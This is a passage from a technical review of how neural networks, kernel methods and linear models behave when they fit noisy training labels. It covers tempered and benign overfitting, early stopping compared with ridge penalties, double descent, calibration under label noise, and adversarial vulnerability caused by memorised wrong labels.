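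When m labels are wrong, the small network has to fit those too. Madhow and Wang add a narrow bump for each wrong label, built from four units that respond to the first input coordinate, and spread the bumps over the layers. The bound becomes

error ≤ order of W(wD + m)/n, times logarithmic factors and the depth factor.

If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, m/n is about p, and the bound is roughly proportional to Wp for a suitable depth. The bound holds even if an adversary who has seen the inputs chooses the wrong labels.

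Madhow and Wang call this a tempered type of result, but it is only an upper bound, so it does not show that the error stays above zero. For p = 0.1 it gives no information, because the proof needs a width W of at least 10, which makes Wp at least 1. For binary networks, by contrast, the limit of the clean error is exactly p.

The bound also gets weaker as n grows. With more inputs, a bump must be narrower to cover one wrong label and no neighbouring example, and its width in the proof shrinks like 1/n². The lifted weights then have to be more precise, which introduces a factor of log n. The theorem therefore holds at a chosen n and remains useful over a range of larger n, but the bound eventually exceeds 1, even though the actual error need not grow with it.

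The bumps in the proof cover a vanishing share of the inputs, so the small network that contains them is a spiky, nearly benign fit. But its lifts are only some of the networks that fit the data, and a typical random fit need not resemble them.

### Architecture or optimiser?

For binary networks with random label flips, a counting argument alone gives a clean error of p, so tempered overfitting does not require gradient descent. The lower bound in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* does not depend on the training method either. Narrow spikes require too large a norm in the Sobolev setting and too many bits in a binary network's description.

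This is consistent with the benign overfitting of two-layer networks when d is far above n², because the theorem for binary networks requires d to be below about √n. The weights of a maximum-margin network are also combinations of training inputs, so they can hold far more than H(p) bits per example, enough for the network to recognise the mislabelled inputs when they recur.

The evidence on how closely trained networks resemble random ones is mixed. Madhow and Wang cite work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that the bias of random weights toward certain functions explains a significant part of the bias of stochastic gradient descent. They also cite Peleg and Hein, who found settings in which extra width helps gradient descent but not randomly drawn interpolating networks. In matrix factorisation, Alexander and colleagues showed that gradient methods can do better than random draws.

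Nobody could run these idealised learners on real data. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, and fitting 1,000 labels with 10% random flips would typically require drawing at least 2^469 (about 10^141) random networks. The theorems also assume that a small network can compute the true labels, which may not be the case for photographs. The theorems for binary networks cover only fully connected layers, while the clearest measurements of an error close to p come from convolutional networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained by gradient descent.

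## Training time: stopping before the noise is fitted

Some of the models that gradient descent passes through predict better than the one that fits the training data exactly. Mallinar and colleagues tracked a fully connected network with four layers of about 500 units through training. They drew the inputs uniformly from a sphere in five-dimensional space and set each label to 1 plus normal noise of variance 1. The best predictor outputs 1 everywhere, so the Bayes risk equals the noise variance, 1.

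Training time t is the learning rate times the number of epochs. Up to about t = 3, training and test error fell together, and the test error came close to 1 at every training-set size n. At about t = 4 the training error dropped below 1, which requires fitting some of the noise. The test error then rose and levelled off at a value above 1 that hardly depended on n. In this task, stopping at t = 3 is therefore benign, while training the same network to the end is tempered.

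The Wide ResNets that sorted photographs of house numbers into zeros and ones behaved the same way. Mallinar and colleagues chose when to stop by two-fold cross-validation, training a network on one half of the data and scoring it on the other. At the chosen epoch, the clean error approached zero as n grew, even with many flipped labels, but the overfitting was tempered after all 60 epochs.

Choosing the stopping time does not require clean labels. When labels are flipped at random with probability p, the error on noisy held-out labels rises with the clean error, so on average both are lowest at the same epoch. As p approaches one half, the differences in noisy error between epochs shrink, and detecting them requires a larger held-out set.

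### Why stopping acts like a ridge penalty

In kernel regression, gradient descent with very small steps fits the labels separately along each eigenvector of the similarity table G. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the model has fitted a share 1 − e^(−ts) of the labels by time t. Ridge regression with penalty c fits a share s/(s + c). The two shares are similar if c = 1/t.

| t × s | Share fitted at time t | Share fitted by ridge with c = 1/t |
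|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

Patterns that many examples share usually have large eigenvalues, so the model learns them first. Noise is spread over all eigenvectors, most of which have small eigenvalues. In the earlier linear example with ten strong coordinates and 1,000 examples, G has ten eigenvalues of about 1,010 and 990 of about 10. At t = 0.01, gradient descent has fitted more than 99.9% of the labels along the ten strong eigenvectors and only about 10% along the others. Stopping there roughly halves the test error added by fitting noise, from 0.02σ² to 0.01σ². The gain is small because the exact fit was already benign, and it is much larger for kernels whose exact fit is tempered.

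*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Alnur Ali, Zico Kolter and Ryan Tibshirani for least-squares regression: the risk of the model at training time t is at most a constant factor above that of ridge regression with penalty c = 1/t. For both methods to fit the same share of the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the penalty must be c = s/(e^(ts) − 1). This is about 1/t for weak eigenvectors and almost zero for strong ones, so no single penalty reproduces a stopped model exactly.

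### A proof for early-stopped networks

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* that networks stopped early can reach the Bayes risk. They studied two-layer ReLU classifiers and trained only the hidden units' weights, by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The inputs must be bounded but can otherwise have any distribution, and the amount of label noise may vary from input to input. If the width and the number of steps grow suitably with n, the test error tends to the Bayes risk and the network's predicted label probabilities tend to the true ones. Training to the end would instead push the predicted probabilities at the training points towards 0 or 1.

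The theorem requires an impractically wide network. For one choice of the theorem's free parameter, the number of steps is √n/8 and the width is n^(20/3). For n = 10,000 training examples, that is about 12 very large steps and about 5 × 10^26 hidden units. The weights stay so close to their initial values that the network does not yet learn new features, and on noisy data training stops well before the network fits the labels.

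Ji and colleagues showed that in one dimension, a classifier's risk stays above the Bayes risk by a constant if the classifier fits every label and never changes its answer between neighbouring examples with the same label. When labels flip with probability p, two neighbours both have flipped labels with probability p², and the classifier is then wrong on the whole gap between them. At p = 0.1, this affects about 1% of the gaps. Ji and colleagues did not prove that stopping is necessary.

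### Large networks that do best at the end

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová question whether deep networks need early stopping. They built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images (2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars). The cats and dogs kept their true labels, and each car was labelled cat or dog by a coin flip. During training, they tracked the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs and the share of cars for which the network did not yet predict the assigned label. They compared networks with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image, trained most of them for 1,500 epochs, and averaged about 30 runs.

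Models with fixed random filters, in which only the output layer was trained, got worse as they memorised the cars, and so did two-layer convolutional networks. The larger networks with four or more layers, including ResNets, reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and their error barely rose afterwards.

If a network can tell cars from animals, it can memorise the cars without changing its answers on cats and dogs. The test set also contained no cars, so the experiment is a favourable case for memorisation. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, too, relabelling cats caused errors mostly on cats.

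Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs instead of cars. Half of those labels were correct by chance, so about 10% of all labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again did best after memorising all the random labels, but with squared loss some of them finished training with a test error visibly above their lowest.

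The other controls gave broadly similar results. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained five architectures of about 2.7 million weights each on cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, with randomly cropped and mirrored images and a learning rate that fell over time. Most runs lasted 2,000 epochs, and the test error settled close to its lowest value. They also varied the optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size and, for one ResNet, the size of the training set (from 1,536 to 9,216 images) and the share of random labels (from 0 to 80%).

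In all these runs, "memorised" means that the network puts each image in its assigned class. The squared training loss was still above zero after 1,500 epochs, so the outputs did not equal the labels exactly.

### A kernel model in which the exact fit is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then found a model in which they could calculate the best stopping time. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and n grows in proportion to d. A share 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, the sign of w·x for a fixed vector w, and the rest are coin flips. The kernel is a function g of the scaled inner product x·x′/d. In high dimension, and apart from a constant that does not affect the error, its similarity table is approximately

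G ≈ μ₁² C + μ⋆² I,  with μ₁² = g′(0) and μ⋆² = g(1) − g(0) − g′(0),

where C is the table of scaled inner products and I the identity matrix. The linear part μ₁²C learns the rule. The higher-order part adds only to the diagonal, as the narrow spike and the weak coordinates did in earlier examples. The fully trained model therefore fits every label but predicts like linear ridge regression with a penalty of

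b = μ⋆²/μ₁².

Ridge regression does best when its penalty equals the noise variance divided by the variance of each true weight. The linear part of the rule accounts for a share a² = (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the labels' variance, and the remainder acts as noise. The best penalty is therefore

b_c = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If b is below b_c, the built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping training early lowers the test error. If b is at least b_c, the test error falls until the model fits the labels exactly. At b = b_c, the exact fit has the lowest error that any of these kernels reaches at any time. The value of b_c does not depend on n/d or on the size of the initial weights.

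On the sphere, the Gaussian kernel can be written as e^(−η(1 − x·x′/d)), where a larger η means a narrower kernel. Its built-in penalty is b = (e^η − 1 − η)/η. The threshold b_c is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 when 50% are.

| η | Built-in penalty b | Best time to stop, 10% random labels | Best time to stop, 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | before the exact fit | before the exact fit |
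| 2 | 2.2 | at the exact fit | before the exact fit |
| 4 | 12.4 | at the exact fit | at the exact fit |

With 10% random labels, the best kernel has η of about 1.2. Training a wider kernel and stopping it early comes close to that error but never reaches it, because early stopping penalises each eigenvector differently. An explicit ridge penalty that makes up the difference between b and b_c reaches that error. For a kernel with b = 1.9, early stopping helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and then it lowers the error by only a few tenths of a percentage point in the range that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plotted.

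The best exact fit can still have a high error. With 10% random labels, the formula gives a clean error of about 25% at 1.5 examples per dimension and 14% at 5.

When b is above b_c, the built-in penalty is too strong, and the model might do better by going past the exact fit. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse an extreme case with no label noise. One coordinate determines the label and has 100 times the variance of each of 50,000 irrelevant ones. The exact fit shrinks the weight on the useful coordinate so much that it needs 500 examples to reach a test error of 0.25, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. The best linear combination of the training inputs needs only about 15 examples, and its predictions overshoot the training labels. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with large steps can find such a model. This has a similar effect to the negative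 ridge penalty that Tsigler and Bartlett studied.

The proof for the kernel model shows that a model can memorise random labels without benefiting from early stopping. It does not explain the deep networks, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová have no evidence that training produces features like those of the best kernel. With Gaussian kernels on 3,072 of the CIFAR-10 images, early stopping helped at some bandwidths and not at others. A kernel that did not benefit from stopping did not always have the lowest error.

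### Is there a conflict with tempered overfitting?

If the test error falls to 15% during training and stays there, stopping early would not lower it. The overfitting is also tempered if more data does not bring that 15% closer to the Bayes risk. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová looked for a rise in test error late in training at a given n, whereas Mallinar and colleagues looked at where the final error settles as n grows, so the two sets of results are mostly compatible.

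The final error in the ResNet controls varied a lot with the training-set size and the share of random labels. But at a fixed training-set size, more random labels also mean fewer correct examples, so these runs cannot show how much of the harm comes from memorising wrong labels and how much comes from having less useful data.

The house-number experiment conflicts with the hypothesis that large, deep image classifiers gain nothing from early stopping, because a Wide ResNet gained a great deal from it. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so a network can classify almost every new image correctly before it fits the wrong labels, and any later damage is easy to see. Cats and dogs are hard to tell apart with a few thousand images, so the network may still be learning useful features while it memorises, which could hide the harm. Training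 length also differed, with 60 epochs in one case and up to 2,000 in the other. Neither experiment isolates these factors.

### Two-layer networks that unlearn their features

For shallow networks, theory favours stopping. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks with m hidden units and squared loss, on inputs with d independent normal coordinates. The label depends on a single direction of the input, plus noise. They let n, d and m grow with n/(md) fixed, and found that training has three phases:

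- At times of order 1, the network finds the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together.
- Between times of order 1 and order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
- From times of order m, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

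Montanari and Urbani call the last phase "feature unlearning", because the network loses the direction it had found.

At a fixed ratio n/(md), wider networks start to overfit later because they need larger output weights to fit noise. A bound that Bartlett proved in 1996 caps the network's fit to random labels at about the average output weight times √(d/n). Since n is proportional to md, √(d/n) is proportional to 1/√m, so the average output weight has to reach order √m. It starts at order 1 and later grows like t/√m, which reaches √m when t is about m.

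If the output weights instead start at order √m, the network learns only the best linear approximation to the true function before it fits the noise. In both cases, the analysis replaces the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions, but simulations of real two-layer networks with d = 200 followed the predicted curves closely.

These results agree with those of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whose two-layer convolutional network also deteriorated. A wide network with a long middle phase could look immune to overfitting only because training ended too soon. This cannot explain the behavior of the deeper networks, which had already fitted all the random labels and which no theory yet covers.

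### A second descent

The test error can also rise during training and then fall again, which researchers call epoch-wise double descent. A common explanation is that a network learns different features at different speeds, so several separate rises and falls add up to one curve.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. All three learned the correctly labelled images first, but ended up fitting the mislabelled ones about equally well. Only the seven-layer network had a second descent. Its test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 and then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The five-layer network's test loss stagnated and the three-layer network's rose, although both trained for a million epochs.

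Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, meaning that it predicts well after fitting noise. They used a single training-set size, so their result does not show that the error tends to the Bayes risk as n grows.

In the two larger networks, the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class moved apart during training, most of all in the later layers. In the largest network, one unit in the second hidden layer began to respond far more strongly than the others at about the time the second descent started. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit compresses the input patterns and leaves more of the network free to store the noise. They did not test this by removing the unit, and similar units appeared late in training in the smaller networks, which had no second descent.

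## The same model under different losses

Kubo and colleagues tracked the test loss of their networks, whereas Mallinar and colleagues counted misclassified images. The same trained model's overfitting can be benign or tempered by one such measure and catastrophic by another.

### Tall spikes between close neighbours

The result can depend on the loss even for a network with a single input. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies regression on random inputs between 0 and 1. The model is the two-layer ReLU network, of any width, that fits all the noisy labels with the smallest weight norm, not counting the weights of its skip connection.

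When test error is the average of |f(x) − y|^q, overfitting is tempered for 1 ≤ q < 2. With probability tending to 1, the error stays within a constant multiple of the best predictor's error, and for normally distributed noise this multiple is of order 1/(2 − q). For q ≥ 2, which includes the usual squared error, the same network's error grows without bound.

Straight lines between the training points would be tempered for every q, but the smallest-norm network does not always follow them. Suppose four neighbouring inputs are 0, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.12, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the curve bends the other way at the two outer points. Straight lines change slope by 100 at 0.01 and by 100 again at 0.11. The network can instead extend the two steep outer lines until they meet at x = 0.06, at a height of 6, where the slope changes once by 200. A slope change of size b at position x adds b√(1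 + x²) to the norm, so the single bend adds 200.4 and the two bends add 200.6. The smallest-norm network uses the single bend because its total is slightly smaller, and so it rises to 6 between two points labelled 1.

The height of such a spike is roughly the length of the middle gap divided by the longer of the two gaps beside it. For the height to exceed h, both neighboring gaps must be shorter than about 1/h of the middle gap. Each is that short with probability about 1/h, so both are with probability about 1/h². The figures in the table use a probability of exactly 1/h² and a spike of height 1 or more in every gap.

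| Spike height | Share of gaps | Added to the mean absolute error | Added to the mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.0099% | 0.018 | 4.6 |

About one gap in ten thousand has a spike so tall that these rare gaps together add as much squared error as the 99% with ordinary spikes. With n examples the tallest spike is about √n high, so by this rough count the squared error grows like ln n. The error would only double between a thousand examples and a million, and an experimenter could easily mistake such slow growth for a plateau.

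The spikes require randomly spaced inputs as well as noise. When Joshi and colleagues placed the inputs on an even grid, a spike could at most double the height of the curve, and overfitting was tempered for every q.

They also found a problem with averaging the error over training sets, as the original definition of tempered overfitting does. To the left of the second input, the network continues the line through the first two points, which can be extremely steep if the points are close together. As a result, the average error is infinite even for q = 1, although almost every large training set gives a moderate error. In classification, only the sign of the output counts, so the height of a spike matters little, and Kornowski and colleagues found tempered overfitting in one dimension.

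### A signal that shrinks but keeps its sign

The loss of signal described for linear regression is another cause of the difference between regression and classification in high dimensions. A model that predicts a tenth of the true value everywhere has 81% of the squared error of a model that always predicts zero, but it gets every sign right.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, worked out when this happens for the shortest linear fit to normally distributed inputs. Let the true function be one strong coordinate, scaled to variance 1. They call the share of its weight that the fit recovers the survival, S, and the typical size of everything else in the prediction the contamination, C. Then

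squared error = (1 − S)² + C²

classification error = 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π.

Accurate regression requires S close to 1 and C close to 0, whereas accurate classification only requires C to be much smaller than S. Flipping labels with probability p multiplies S by 1 − 2p, which does little harm to classification as long as p is clearly below one half.

Suppose there are d weak coordinates of variance 1 and far fewer than n strong ones of variance v. In these terms, their theorem on the limit of large n gives two thresholds:

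- regression succeeds if v is far above d/n
- classification succeeds if v is far above √(d/n).

Between the thresholds, the classification error goes to zero, while the squared error approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. Below both thresholds, classification is no better than chance. The next table applies the two formulas, with approximate values of S and C, to 1,000 examples with ten million weak coordinates and one strong coordinate. The regression labels are clean, and 10% of the classification labels are wrong. The thresholds in this example are 10,000 and 100.

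| Variance of the strong coordinate | Squared error, relative to predicting zero | Clean classification error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 48% |

Label noise does not cause the failure in regression, since with so many weak coordinates it would add only about 0.0001σ² to the squared error. Under the original definition, overfitting is still tempered if the squared error tends to that of predicting zero, because that limit is finite.

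The choice of training loss matters much less in this setting. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that with enough weak directions, every training example lies exactly on the margin. The maximum-margin classifier is then the same as the shortest fit to the labels +1 and −1, so gradient descent on the logistic loss and on the squared loss leads to the same classifier. With equal variances, it is enough for the number of coordinates d to exceed about 10n ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about 70,000 coordinates. In their simulations, the two classifiers also matched at lower dimensions than the proof requires. They expect the results to hold for independent coordinates that are not normally distributed, but not for kernels, whose features can depend on one another.

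### Growing confidence, including in the mistakes

After a classifier fits every training label, further training on the logistic loss mainly makes its scores larger, so its classification error hardly changes. Its log-loss, the logistic loss on test examples, depends on the size of the scores as well as their sign. For example, if a classifier gives every new input a score of the same size and gets the sign right for 90% of them, its error is 10% whatever that size is, but its log-loss changes with the size.

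| Size of the score | Stated confidence | Classification error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 10% | 0.52 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 10% | 0.51 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 10% | 5.0 |

The log-loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true accuracy. As confidence rises further, the loss on correct predictions can barely fall, while the loss on each mistake grows in proportion to the score. The mistakes may all be due to flipped test labels, so even a classifier that reaches the Bayes risk can have a log-loss that grows without bound.

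In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied normally distributed inputs with at least as many dimensions as examples and labels drawn from a logistic model. They proved that if training never stops, the log-loss goes to infinity and the error in the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant. With the best stopping time, both the excess log-loss and the error in the probabilities go to zero as the number of examples grows, for every problem of this kind. Finding that time requires the true weights, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical stopping rule.

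The classification error can also rise. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with d = 2,000, n = 1,000 and variances that fall like 1/i², both errors were small at a well-chosen stopping time and rose once the model began to interpolate. They also proved that for some problems with few useful directions and slightly more than n ln n directions in all, every interpolating classifier has an excess classification error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound from its value at 1,000 examples would take 1,000⁴ examples, or a trillion. An early-stopped model needs only polynomially many examples.

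### Calibration measured with noisy labels

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs it labels with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

The most recent measurements, from November 2026, show a gap in the opposite direction from the one interpolation theory predicts. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri fine-tuned a model of about 395 million weights for four epochs on 2,818 short messages, each with a question and a list of possible answers. They replaced some training labels with random wrong ones and tested on 1,065 messages with unaltered labels.

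| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4 |

The model became under-confident when trained on noisy labels. At 10% noise, the calibration error alone would not reveal this, because it is close to its value without noise. Khan and Misri suggest that the wrong labels may spread the model's probability over wrong answers, and that the training procedure may contribute by rescaling the model's confidence using a held-back part of the same noisy data. Their runs cannot separate the two causes. Each noisy setting had one run.

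A short fine-tuning run probably did not memorise most of the wrong labels. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when a network does memorise them. They assume that every possible input occurs once in the training set, with one randomly drawn noisy label. The network then repeats these labels with a confidence of 1, so its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. With 20% wrong labels, its accuracy is about 80% and its calibration error about 20 points.

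This happens even if the training loss accounts for the noise. Feng and colleagues corrected the loss using the exact probability that each class was mislabeled as each other class. With unlimited data, this correction would give the best classifier and perfect calibration. In their experiments, test accuracy rose early, then fell with longer training to the level of a network trained without the correction.

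Errors in the test labels change the measurement itself. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers test labels that change to one of the other K − 1 classes at random with probability ε. A prediction then counts as correct if it matches an intact label, or if it is wrong and happens to match a corrupted one. If A is the true accuracy, the measured accuracy is

(1 − ε)A + (1 − A)ε/(K − 1).

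For ten classes and ε = 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence matches the noisy labels only 76% of the time, so it looks over-confident by 19 percentage points. If ε is known, one can invert the formula at each confidence level without knowing which labels are wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to Khan and Misri's model, which had a mean confidence of about 71% at 20% noise and was under-confident by 12 points on clean test labels. If the test labels had the same share of random errors, its accuracy would be between 67% and 70%, and it would look slightly over-confident.

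### Memorised labels as weak points

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra suggested that memorised wrong labels may also explain adversarial examples. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and tested it in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). They define the adversarial error as the share of inputs for which the model gives the wrong answer at some point within a given distance.

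Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common clusters, each with a single true class. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of about 76,000 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label in every cluster. Any classifier that fits those labels then makes a mistake within one cluster's diameter of every input. On these data, the spiky model from the ten-example data set would have a clean error of zero and an adversarial error of 100%.

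In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer network.

With little pixel noise, the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and its ordinary and adversarial test errors were both low. With more pixel noise, it fitted every label, and over a range of flip rates ordinary test error stayed near zero while adversarial error jumped. Most successful attacks ended close to a mislabelled training image of the other class. Far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. On the full MNIST data, adversarial error also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary error.

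Adversarial training reduced memorisation when Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images (9,000 images). A normally trained network fitted all the random labels. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted nearly nine tenths of the random labels.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. For any inputs in a bounded region, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least 1/4 once n is large enough. The required n grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the region and could exceed 10^784 for MNIST-sized images, but the experiments showed the effect at 50,000 examples.

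No general theorem can close this gap, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed a task on a sphere in which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy labels and still resists small attacks. For d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10^13 examples. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore come partly from the shape of the functions they learn, which let each wrong label affect a larger region than necessary.

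In the earlier linear regression example with ten strong coordinates, 100,000 weak ones and 1,000 examples, label noise adds only about 0.02σ² to the test error, which corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.14σ. But the part of the weight vector that fits the noise has length about 10σ, so an attacker who shifts an input by 0.1 in the worst direction, about 2% of the input's length, moves the prediction by about σ.

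More generally, this length is about σ√(n/T), where T is the total variance of the weak coordinates. When the strong coordinates have fixed variance, benign overfitting needs T to be far below n, so the length grows as the overfitting becomes more benign. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the shortest fit is always vulnerable to adversarial perturbations in the benign setting, even when the true function is not. Under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small.

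Overfitting can be benign under adversarial training when the classes are well separated. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies linear classifiers on two noisy clusters. With adversarial training and moderate attacks, the classifiers fit the wrong labels and still come close to the best possible ordinary and adversarial error. Zhang and colleagues' work on vision transformers cites an extension to two-layer networks.

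### What a report of "benign" must state

A report of benign overfitting needs to name the test loss, because the same model can do much worse under one loss than another. For example, when the smallest-norm network is fit to one-dimensional data, its overfitting is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. A claim about security must also give the size of the attack.

The type of label noise matters even when the noise rate is the same. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that the model already tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for random replacements. For adversarial error, random noise can be worse. Paleka and Sanyal trained a ResNet-34 to interpolate CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong, and found it almost as robust as a network trained on the original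 labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. The annotators' mistakes fell mostly on unusual images, which have few neighbours that a wrong label could make vulnerable to attack.

Finally, anyone reporting a test error has to state whether the test labels are clean. If labels are flipped at random, a formula converts between classification error on clean labels and on noisy ones, but it fails when the label errors depend on the input. If a model and the annotators make the same mistakes on 5% of images, the measured error is zero and the clean error is 5%. For other losses, the difference can be much larger. A classifier that gives every new input a score of magnitude 50 with the correct sign has a log-loss of almost zero on clean test labels, and of 5 when a tenth of them are flipped.
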